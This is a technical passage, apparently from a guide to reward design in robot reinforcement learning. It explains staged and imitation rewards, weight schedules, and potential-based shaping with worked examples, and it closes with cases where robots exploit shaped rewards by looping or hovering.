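Another remedy is to keep the kernel fixed and make the commands harder over time. With σ = 0.5, the reward is steepest at an error of 0.5 m/s, so a robot that can't yet walk learns best from a command of about that speed. Raising the commanded speed as the robot improves keeps the error in the range where the kernel has a slope. *MuJoCo Playground* first trains walking robots to turn at up to 1.2 radians per second and then widens the range to about 6.3. Many of the new commands are far beyond the robot's ability, but training draws commands at random from the range, so some are only slightly faster than it can already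 manage.

Rudin and colleagues did the same with terrain. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8-metre square started its next attempt on harder ground, such as higher stairs, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance went back a level. Robots that completed the hardest level returned to a random one, so that the policy would still work on easier ground. Lee adds that the final mix of commands and terrain must still match the conditions in which the robot will work, because a policy can become good at the training schedule and fail at the job.

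### Reach, grasp, lift and place

A robot arm has to complete its task in a certain order, so its reward usually has a term for each stage. A robot maker's tutorial, *How to Build a Robot Arm RL Grasping System in Isaac Lab*, gives a typical example for lifting a cube to a target in the air. It adapts code from Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning software, and a training log in NVIDIA's *Environment Setup and Validation* lists the same six terms. Four of them reward progress:

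- reaching: 1 × (1 − tanh(distance from gripper to cube / 5 cm))
- lifting: 15 if the cube's centre is more than 2.5 cm high
- coarse tracking: 16 × (1 − tanh(distance from cube to target / 30 cm)), only while the cube is lifted
- fine tracking: 5 × (1 − tanh(distance from cube to target / 5 cm)), only while the cube is lifted

The other two are small penalties on the action rate and on joint speeds. Without them, the rewards per step are:

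| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | 0.0007 |
| Gripper 5 cm from the cube | 0.24 |
| Gripper at the cube, cube on the table | 1 |
| Cube lifted, 30 cm from the target | 19.8 |
| Cube lifted, 5 cm from the target | 30.6 |
| Cube at the target | 37 |

Distance terms make a reward easier to optimise, but a real arm needs a camera system to measure the distances, and a robot can collect their reward without finishing the task, as when the peg rests beside its block. The weights here discourage this, because a step with the cube in the air earns at least 15 times as much reward as a step spent hovering next to it.

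The lifting bonus creates a sharp jump in reward, which strongly reinforces the robot's first accidental lift. But it depends on a height threshold, as in the flipped-brick example. The cube's centre starts 1.5 cm above the table, which suggests that its sides are 3 cm long. If the cube were tipped up onto one corner, its centre would be at 2.6 cm, just over the threshold, and the robot would earn the bonus without grasping anything. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* is stricter and requires the cube to be more than 4 cm high and within 5 cm of the gripper. This excludes a cube the arm has knocked into the air, but not one it props up with its fingers.

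Making later terms conditional on earlier ones also keeps the stages in order. If the tracking terms were active from the start, the arm could earn them by pushing the cube along the table until it was underneath the target. *Isaac Gym* uses a smoother version of this for its helicopter. It multiplies the reward for closeness by a factor that grows when the helicopter flies steadily, so steady flight earns little far from the target.

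The bonuses must also rise fast enough. In the Lift task of robosuite, a library of simulated arm tasks, the arm gets up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and a total of 2.25 once it lifts the cube. In the Door task, reaching and turning the handle give at most 0.25 each, while an open door gives 1. In both tasks, success gives at least 1.8 times as much reward per step as the best unfinished state. *GS-Playground* uses a riskier weighting, with 20 for closing the gripper once it has reached the cube and only 8 for lifting, so most of the reward is for an intermediate step.

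None of these cube-lifting rewards covers placing. Under the tutorial's reward, setting the cube down on the table would reduce the reward from 37 per step to about 1, because the cube would drop below the lifting threshold. A designer who wanted the arm to place the cube would need to add a stage worth more than 37 per step and a test for whether the gripper had let go.

For a cube-picking arm that works from camera images, *MuJoCo Playground* gives the dense reward terms only for new progress. At each step, the arm receives the amount by which its score exceeds its previous best in that attempt, or nothing if it doesn't. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 would produce rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.2. The arm therefore gains nothing by hovering or by repeatedly moving away and coming back. However, the reward now depends on the best score so far, which the current camera image doesn't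 show, so it can be harder for the algorithm to predict.

### Imitating a reference motion

Natural-looking movement is hard to describe with formulas for posture and gait. Instead, the designer can supply a reference motion, either recorded from a person or computed for the robot, and reward the robot for matching it at each moment. A typical term is

exp(−(sum of squared joint-angle errors)/σ)

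Small errors add up over many joints. If each of 20 joints is off by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the squared errors sum to 0.8 and the reward with σ = 0.5 is 0.20. At 0.5 radians per joint, the reward is 0.00005 and again has almost no slope. A much wider kernel would avoid this.

Reference motions make a reward easier to optimise, because they give the robot a full-body target at every step. They also help with fidelity if the designer cares about style. However, they reward the robot for copying a motion even where the task calls for a different one, and somebody has to produce a motion the robot's body can perform. The match between the robot's pose and the reference is easy to compute, since robots measure their own joint angles.

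*Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023) shows how the imitation term interacts with the other reward terms. When the imitation weight was too low, a simulated humanoid quickly learned to collect the reward for following speed commands, but its imitation reward stopped rising and its gait looked unnatural. With imitation as the main reward and no command tracking, it walked using its whole body but was unstable. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights until each positive term contributed about the same amount per attempt. The terms for keeping the trunk upright and level then had little effect, because the reference motion already covered those goals, but the action-rate term still had a strong effect.

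### Changing the weights during training

A penalty that stops an untrained robot from exploring may help a trained one, so many designers change the weights during training. The cube-lifting tutorial starts with a weight of 0.0001 on both motion penalties and raises it to 0.1 after 10,000 steps. In the 2023 humanoid study, the termination penalty instead started large and faded to zero as attempts grew longer. *MuJoCo Playground* teaches a four-legged robot to stand up before adding a penalty for joint speed, and Lee suggests fading out distance rewards once the robot has learned to pursue the final objective.

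With the tutorial's numbers, seven joints each moving at 1 radian per second incur a speed penalty of 0.0007 per step before the change and 0.7 after it. An arm that has learned to lift the cube earns around 20 to 37 per step, so the change hardly affects it. But an arm that has only learned to reach earns at most 1, so after the change it has much less incentive to keep moving and discover how to lift. The schedule works only if the arm learns fast enough, so a reward that suits one algorithm could fail with a slower one.

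The change also disturbs the learning algorithm. Most algorithms for robots train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return from each state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra penalty of 0.7 at every step lowers the true return by about 70, and the critic's estimates are too high by that much until training corrects them. Lee warns that abrupt changes can create loopholes or leave the policy optimised for an intermediate objective, and recommends keeping the final objective in the reward throughout.

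Tying the schedule to the robot's performance is safer. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, increase their penalties as the average attempt gets longer, so the penalties stay weak while the robot still falls over quickly. The designer still has to choose how fast they grow.

Any schedule makes the total return a poor measure of progress compared with a fixed task metric, because a falling return may mean either a worse policy or stricter scoring. Rudin and colleagues had to switch off their terrain levels to compare training runs by total reward, since better robots moved to harder ground and earned less there.

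### Proximity, completion and effort

Few researchers have tested systematically which terms are necessary. The most thorough attempt comes from the study of human–computer interaction, where Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained 517 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Their reward was

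r = w₁ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0) − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. With only the completion bonus, it learned to press one of the buttons. With only the distance term, it moved to the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it. Success stayed below 25% in both cases. It was nearly perfect when the reward combined the distance term, which made it easier to optimise, with the completion bonus, which kept it faithful to the task. The same combination was also nearly perfect in a pointing task where the fingertip had to stay inside a sphere for half a second.

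In the third task, however, the arm had to follow a moving sphere and earned the bonus at every step its fingertip was inside the sphere. The bonus alone was enough for accurate tracking.

The arm could also succeed without any effort term, and adding one often made it fail. If the weight was too high, the arm held itself out straight, stopped below the buttons or didn't move at all. How much effort it tolerated depended on the formula for distance d, in metres:

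| Distance penalty | Slope at 30 cm | Slope at 1 cm | Button-pressing results with bonus and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 1 | At least 96% success with every effort formula |
| d² | 0.6 | 0.02 | Often successful but considerably slower |
| (1 − e^(−10d))/10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Lower success with two of the four effort formulas |

The slopes of the formulas suggest why. Under the exponential formula, a distant arm gains very little reward by moving closer, so even a modest effort penalty can outweigh the gain. Under the squared formula, the gain from moving closer fades just before the finger reaches the target. With plain distance, the gain per unit of distance is the same everywhere.

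The weights needed less careful tuning than designers might expect. Without an effort term, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success at pressing buttons, while 0.25 was too low. Larger bonuses slowed learning, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. In the tracking task, where the agent received the bonus repeatedly, weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 was harmful.

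Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a distance term and a completion bonus, keeping the bonus small if the robot can earn it more than once per trial, and adding an effort term only if the movement is unstable. They tested this on two new tasks. When the arm drove a toy car with a joystick, distance and bonus together gave 100% success, distance alone 40% and the bonus alone 0%. In a typing task, the arm got at most 10% of characters wrong after two million training steps, whereas earlier work used five million steps and a two-stage training programme.

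These were simulated human arms, and the researchers trained only one policy for some combinations, including all those without a distance term. A simulation of button-pressing also doesn't capture overheating motors or worn gears, which are reasons to include an effort term for a real robot.

### Shorter recipes for humanoids

Humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms. Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten, and add one only if they find it necessary. Their walking reward consists of:

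- tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate
- a target height for the swinging foot
- a penalty for straying from a default pose
- penalties that keep the feet parallel and uncrossed
- a survival bonus
- penalties for tilting the torso
- an action-rate penalty

With this reward, two humanoid models, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned to walk on rough ground while being pushed, in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The policies also worked on the real robots. Training to copy human motions, such as a dance of more than two minutes, used another short reward from an earlier system called BeyondMimic and ran on four larger graphics cards.

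Training takes only 15 minutes mostly because the learning algorithms reuse old experience and thousands of simulated robots run in parallel. PPO, the usual algorithm for such robots, learned the same walking tasks much more slowly. The ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, all concern the algorithm's settings, such as the discount factor (0.97 worked better for walking and 0.99 for copying motions). Because none of them removes a reward term, the results show that this short list is sufficient for the two robots, but not which terms matter most or whether an even shorter list would work.

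A short reward can also produce different gaits with different algorithms. *FastTD3* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that PPO and its own algorithm learned noticeably different gaits from the same reward. The researchers had to strengthen the penalties to get a smooth gait from their algorithm. In the later paper, they aim for nearly identical rewards across algorithms and robots, and report that the same terms work with PPO and both of their own methods.

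The number of terms a designer needs depends heavily on how the trained policy will be used. *Isaac Gym* used only three terms to teach ANYmal to walk on flat ground in simulation: forward speed, turning speed and torque. It used a longer reward for rough ground and transfer to the real robot. The reward in *HLO-AMP*, from November 2026, still has 11 terms, most of which penalise things that could damage a machine, such as saturated motors, joints near their limits and contact forces above 6,000 newtons.

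## Potential-based shaping

Most hand-written rewards pay a robot for being in a good state, such as having its gripper near a cube. This is direct shaping, and it can make staying near success worth more than success itself. Suppose a robot earns 10 for entering its goal, which ends the attempt, and its designer adds 0.5 for every step it spends beside the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering there forever has a return of

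0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

while going straight in earns 10. The attempt doesn't have to be endless for this to matter, because hovering earns more than 10 within 23 steps. A bonus below 0.1 per step would be safe here, but the safe size changes with the goal reward and the discount factor.

Potential-based shaping instead pays for changes in a state's score. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and adds

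F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the task reward. Let the state beside the goal have a potential of 0.5 and the goal a potential of 0. Entering now pays 10 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = 9.5. Each step of hovering pays 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, which adds up to −0.5 over an endless attempt.

| Reward | Enter the goal | Hover forever | Advantage of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
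| With direct shaping | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| With potential-based shaping | 9.5 | −0.5 | 10 |

The robot still gets some guidance. If it arrives beside the goal from a state with a potential of 0, it earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If it then backs away to that state, it loses 0.5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.495, so moving back and forth earns nothing overall.

### The theorem and its proof

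In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, for any potential function, adding the shaping reward F to a task with discounted rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged (as restated by Bahrpeyma). They were responding to an experiment in which an agent received shaping rewards for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

The proof that F is safe needs only one line of algebra. Take a three-step attempt through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

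[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

What the robot gains on arriving at s₁ cancels what it gives up on leaving, and the same happens at s₂. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first of these terms is zero if the attempt ends in a state with zero potential. If the attempt never ends, the term shrinks towards zero, provided the potentials have a fixed limit. Either way,

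return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the robot's actions, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument applies from any later state s, where the value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

The sum of the shaping rewards telescopes along every path, regardless of what the robot can observe. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to policies that observe only part of their surroundings, as the policies of nearly all robots with cameras do. The program that computes the potential can use a full map even if the policy has none.

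The theorem also has a necessity half. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that no other form of shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive number. Other forms can still preserve it in particular environments, so a designer who knows something about the environment may have more options. For example, adding 1 for a miss and subtracting 1 for a hit is harmless for the ball-throwing robot that hits its bin half the time whatever it does, but would be disastrous for a robot that could learn to aim.

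Bahrpeyma describes several other safe forms, which Forbes and colleagues developed for bonuses that reward curiosity. One takes back every bonus later in the same attempt, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at step 10 requires a deduction of about 1.65 at step 60. Another uses the learner's value estimates to correct any bonus that would make a worse action look better. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard to explore, this form kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. However, its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

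### The ideal potential

A potential can be safe and still useless. Ng, Harada and Russell singled out one especially good choice, the optimal value function, which is the best return available from each state. Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal, γ is 0.9, and entering the goal pays 1. The optimal values are 0.81 at three steps away, 0.9 at two and 1 at one. The goal itself has a value of 0 because the attempt is over. With these values as potentials, the rewards are:

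| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three steps away to two | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| From two steps away to one | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| From one step away into the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Back from two steps away to three | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |

Every correct move receives a reward of 0 and every mistake is penalised immediately, so the reward horizon is a single step. The penalty equals the resulting loss in the best available return. Stepping back reduces that return from 0.9 to 0.729, so the penalty is 0.171.

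Designers rarely know the optimal values, but they may have an approximation. According to Jeon and colleagues, Westenbroek and colleagues used a simulation to compute a value function for a cart balancing a pole, then used that function to shape learning on the real machine. The discount factor could then be zero, meaning the robot considered only its next reward. When the value function was too inaccurate, the discount factor had to be higher.

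For a robot that has to reach a goal, the usual substitute is distance to the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two versions on a nine-by-nine grid, where a line of lava with one gap separated the start from the goal. One potential used straight-line distance, and the other used the length of the shortest safe path. A third condition gave a one-way bonus that rewarded straight-line progress but did not penalise retreating. The agent saw only a seven-by-seven area, and they ran each condition ten times.

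| Added to the goal reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early attempts ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| One-way bonus | 0% | 10 | 8% |

The straight-line potential draws the agent towards the lava, much as a distance reward draws a peg towards the outside of its block. Results with this potential were statistically indistinguishable from those without shaping, and the agent learned faster with the shortest-path potential than in either case. The one-way bonus is not a potential difference, and an agent could collect about 2 by moving back and forth between two squares forever, while reaching the goal gave a reward of at most 1.

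A good potential didn't always help. On an easier map with a wall instead of lava, and with the agent's view reduced to five by five, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. All ten runs without shaping learned. The researchers couldn't establish the cause.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found another way to understand these rewards. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After each step it moves the relevant estimate by a fraction of the error

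r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state) − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compared two learners with the same experiences and proved that both change their estimates by the same amount at every step. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other receives only the task reward but starts with each estimate equal to the state's potential.

For the step back on the three-step chain, both learners have the same error. The first learner's error is −0.171 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.171, and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state therefore behaves identically for both learners. This includes always taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random exploration.

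A designer using a small table of value estimates can therefore skip the shaping rewards and enter the potentials as the initial estimates. The equivalence also helps explain why a bad potential does no lasting harm in theory, since learning eventually corrects bad initial estimates. The correction can still take a long time, especially, as Wiewiora warns, if those estimates are too low.

Even the ideal potential is sensitive to the Q-table's starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 1 or at −1, Q-learning failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked fairly well. Starting just below 0 worked best, because a single try then raises the estimate for an optimal action and lowers it for a mistake.

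Few robots learn from a table, and a neural network's starting estimates are hard to set state by state, so a shaping reward is a more practical way to supply the same information. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a version of the equivalence for algorithms with a critic, in which the errors match exactly if the critic's estimates are lower by Φ. But the critic has to learn those lower estimates, which may be difficult if Φ depends on a map that isn't among its inputs. Many training programs also rescale rewards during training, which makes the match only approximate.

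### Potentials that change during training

The potential can improve during training, for instance if it comes from a network that is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

γΦₖ₊₁(next state) − Φₖ(current state)

where Φₖ is the potential function in use at step k. The terms cancel because the robot gives up the same number on leaving a state as it gained on arriving.

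This is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose a state's potential is 2 when the robot arrives, and an update raises it to 3 before the robot leaves. A program that looks up the potential again when the robot leaves adds 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 to the reward for arriving and subtracts 3 one step later, which is worth 2.97 after discounting. The robot loses 0.99 because the potential was updated. Storing the 2 and using it for both steps avoids this.

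Bahrpeyma points out that when an algorithm reuses old experience, updating only the arrival half of a stored shaping reward means the terms no longer cancel. Updating both halves with the newest potential gives a shaping reward that is valid at that moment, but each further update slightly changes the problem the algorithm is solving. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover how this affects learning.

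If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't extend to changing potentials either.

### A test on a humanoid

Jeon and colleagues compared direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run. All runs used the same eight-term baseline reward for following commands smoothly and safely. One group used only this baseline. A second group added direct rewards for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m, and straight, symmetrical legs. A third added the same three terms as potentials. Each group had ten runs.

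All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 updates. The potential-based group did so slightly faster and earned slightly more baseline reward. The groups differed more clearly in consistency. The variance of the baseline reward between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with no shaping.

The shaping terms did improve the gait. Without them, the humanoid ran with its legs turned inward, probably because this made it more stable early in training, and it often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Direct shaping also kept the body closer to the target height, averaging 0.596 m compared with 0.639 m for potential-based shaping.

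The potentials were also much easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each of the three terms separately, from 0.1 to 10 times its normal value. The potential-based versions worked across most of this range. Large direct rewards made the humanoid neglect its commands, and a large reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a runner naturally leans and sways.

Their reward weights may explain this. Following commands perfectly earns 15 per step, and with direct shaping, keeping the body perfectly upright earns another 5. At ten times the normal weight, the upright reward rises to 50 per step, over three times the reward for following commands. The potential-based version has a normal weight of 1, and its rewards add up to the change in potential between the start and end of an attempt. Even at ten times the normal weight, that total is at most 10 for the whole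 attempt, less than the 15 earned by following commands perfectly for one step.

That calculation relies on Jeon and colleagues' decision to leave the discount factor out of the shaping term. They did so because training was unstable with it, but the change technically gives up policy invariance. The full formula can penalise progress when time steps are short, as they often are on robots. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions per second with a discount factor of 0.99, and its potential rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten seconds, or by 0.001 per step. Halfway there, a step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.501 − 0.5, or about −0.004, while standing still gives −0.005. Moving is still the better choice, but once the potential exceeds about 0.1, every step forward has a negative shaping reward.

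### Shifting the potential

The sign of the reward matters because a learner compares each action with others it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko worked out when a first try makes an action look better. If all of Q-learning's estimates start at the same value, the estimate for an action rises if

task reward + shaping reward > (1 − γ) × starting value

If a task gives a reward of −1 per step, potentials lie between 0 and 1, and value estimates start at 0, the shaped reward is negative for every step that doesn't end the attempt, however good the step is. An action's estimate therefore falls after the robot tries it, so the robot has to try all the alternatives and the potential gives little guidance.

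They correct this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. With γ = 0.95, a constant of −20 adds 1 to every reward before the last step, which cancels the step cost. Good moves can then have positive rewards and bad moves negative ones, while the best policy stays the same.

Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values in a grid world with a goal reward. For each value, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. They also tested shifts on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step. They used a neural-network version of Q-learning, with the car's speed as the potential. Of the shifts they tested, only adding 0 or 1 per step solved the task reliably, and adding 1 worked best, as the theory predicts.

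A drawback of the shift is that the last step of an attempt gives a reward of about 20 wherever the attempt ends, because a potential near −20 must return to zero there. In a grid world with a penalty for each step, some runs with the correct shift kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had run out of time.

A shift also cannot correct the sign of the reward for very small steps. For these, Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially, which makes the smallest improvement that receives a positive reward the same everywhere. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, that improvement is about 0.003, which is still three times what the robot in the example achieves per step.

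Evidence from other algorithms is less encouraging. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted their shortest-path potential to stop the loops, two of ten runs still never learned, compared with three before. They chose this test after seeing the first results, and the groups are too small for a difference of one run to show that the shift helped.

### Potentials from vision-language models

For most of its history, potential-based shaping required a person to write the potential, but recent methods learn it. *Beyond Pixels (2026)* fits symbolic potential functions to a few demonstrations for real robots. *Reward-Zero (2026)* has a vision-language model caption the current scene and uses the caption's similarity to a description of the goal as the potential. *Rewarding DINO (2026)* adds an image-based reward model to a simple success reward, and uses the model as a potential because this leaves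 the best policy unchanged.

The guarantee is especially useful when the reward model makes mistakes. If the model gives a high score to a gripper hovering above a cup, direct shaping rewards the robot for every step it stays there. If the same score is used as a potential, the robot gains reward once, on arriving, and later loses that reward.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested how many mistakes a potential can tolerate. They showed small vision-language models pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and asked them to choose the image closer to the goal. A network trained on these choices supplied the potential, which they kept below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which gave a reward of 1, would still be worthwhile.

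The models chose correctly 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The arm still learned faster than with the success reward alone on all five main tasks, including one where only 55% of the choices were right. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the same kind of learned score as the reward itself. When Müller and Kudenko added that score directly to the success reward for comparison, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks.

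In another test, with 20 runs per setting, the researchers replaced the model with a program that made errors at a chosen rate. Learning became clearly more efficient once at least 60% of the choices were right. The arm learned to open a door even when every choice was wrong, though slowly at first.

Real robots have little time to practise, so a potential needs to do more than avoid lasting harm. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) focus on setbacks in *Event2Reward*. If a cup slips from the gripper and the predicted progress keeps rising, the shaping reward credits the action that dropped it. The robot will eventually lose that credit, but possibly not within half an hour of practice. They therefore trained their model on recordings labelled to show where robots stalled, lost progress or recovered. Nobody had to specify how much progress remains after a cup is dropped, only that it is less than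 before.

The average success rates after 30 minutes of training on real Franka arms were:

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| With Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| With Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Across 40 simulated tasks, Event2Reward raised success by 18 percentage points over the success reward alone.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, tested the form of the shaping reward. On three real tasks, their full method succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without policy-invariant shaping, the success rate fell to 41.3%, and the robot tended to reach a "good-enough" state and stop.

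For example, suppose a robot's only reward is the change in its progress, which has reached 0.9. Its last move will either finish the task, for a gain of 0.1, or drop the object and bring progress back to 0.3, for a loss of 0.6. If the robot can't recover from a drop, the move is worthwhile only if it works more than six times in seven. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 for success, plus potential-based shaping, the move is worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

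However, Tan and colleagues also use their progress model to decide when the robot has succeeded, counting the task as complete once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model wrongly gives an unfinished task 0.96, the task reward counts it as a success. Potential-based shaping does not correct this error, because it leaves the optimal policies under the task reward unchanged.

### Why most robot rewards still use direct shaping

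Jeon and colleagues observed in 2023 that most successful robot learning used direct shaping, which remains common. *Network-Co-Designed Dynamic Sparsification for Dependable Distributed Robot Learning over 3GPP Networks (2026)*, for example, penalises legged robots whenever they stray from a set body height or a default posture.

Designers often want these terms to change the best policy. If a humanoid has to keep its body at 0.60 m, the extra 4 cm it gained with potential-based shaping is an error. A potential can steer training away from an awkward gait that also performs badly, such as running with the legs turned inward, but it can't rule out one that earns the highest task return, because that gait is still the best policy.

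Potential-based shaping also requires a task reward that defines the task by itself, and many hand-written rewards don't include one. In the cube-lifting reward from the Isaac Lab tutorial, all the positive terms reward reaching, lifting or tracking. If the designer converted all of them into potentials, only the movement penalties would remain as the task reward, and the best policy would be to keep still. The movement penalties can't be converted into ordinary potentials because they depend on the robot's actions, and an ordinary potential depends only on the state.

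Rewards written by language models have increased the number of direct terms. *When LLM Reward Design Fails (2026)* notes that its generated rewards don't have to take the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Converting such rewards to that form afterwards may not help. In *MAPL (2026)*, which trained simulated robots to walk, shaping by potential differences often made training with language-model rewards unstable or caused it to level off early.

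Some designers reward changes in a potential without keeping the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model (2026)* teaches a simulated infant to roll over with a reward of 100 times the change in a progress score at each step, plus 500 for a completed roll. The difference omits the discount factor, as it did in Jeon and colleagues' reward for their humanoid.

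## How shaping changes the optimal policy

A robot may hover beside its goal because hovering is the best policy under the shaped reward, or because it hasn't learned how to finish, even though finishing is still the best policy. The two failures look the same on video but need different fixes. Better exploration, longer training or a few demonstrations may help a robot that hasn't learned to finish. If the reward favours hovering, they will at best make the robot hover more reliably.

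The peg resting beside its block can be a case of either. Suppose an attempt lasts up to 100 steps and the idle peg earns 0.80 per step. A successful insertion takes ten steps, with a reward of about 0.7 for each of the first nine and 1 for the last. Ignoring discounting, the returns are:

| Rule | Stay beside the block | Insert the peg |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt continues after insertion | 80 | 97 |
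| The attempt ends at insertion | 80 | 7 |

Under the first rule the idle robot is stuck. Under the second, it has found a very good policy for the wrong reward.

To tell which failure it is, a designer can script a successful attempt, or guide the arm through one by hand, and calculate its return with the reward and discount factor used in training. If idling has a higher return, the reward ranks it above this successful attempt. If its return is lower, idling isn't optimal, although a third behaviour might still beat both. A success rate that falls while the return keeps rising is another warning sign.

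### Loops that pay

The best-known example of an agent riding in loops to collect shaping rewards comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. Learning just to balance took about 500 falls, according to *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998). In the first experiments with a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards it and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius.

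Circling earns reward because half of every lap leads towards the goal. If each metre of approach earned 1 (a made-up figure), a lap with a radius of 30 metres would earn 60. Seventeen laps would then earn 1,020, more than the 1,000 earned by riding the whole kilometre.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Every move between positions costs 1, a move towards the goal earns an extra 3, and entering the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle can always earn more by putting off the finish. With discounting, the best policy depends on γ:

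| Discount factor | Ride from the far end to the goal | Go forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 106 | 501 |

The two returns are equal at a discount factor of about 0.995. Below that, a bicycle that goes back and forth is stuck in a suboptimal policy. Raising the discount factor past this point to make a robot more far-sighted can therefore make the loop optimal.

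Subtracting 3 from the reward for every backward move fixes this. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it does without shaping. The amounts added and subtracted are the differences between successive potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

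*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot that is rewarded for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. If a goal earned 10 and a touch 0.5, vibrating for four seconds at five touches a second would earn as much as a goal. If having the ball instead carried a potential of 0.5, the robot would lose 0.5 each time it lost contact, and vibrating would earn nothing. Parr's general test, for tasks without discounting, is that the shaping rewards around any closed loop of states must add up to zero.

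In a 20-by-20 grid version of the bicycle problem, Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded every move to the right or down, because the goal was in the bottom right corner. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per encouraged move, the agent earns about 32 by making the 38 moves to the goal, but about 50 by alternating between right and left forever. The agent performed worse with practice because practice helped it find this loop.

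### Rewards that make the robot end early or never finish

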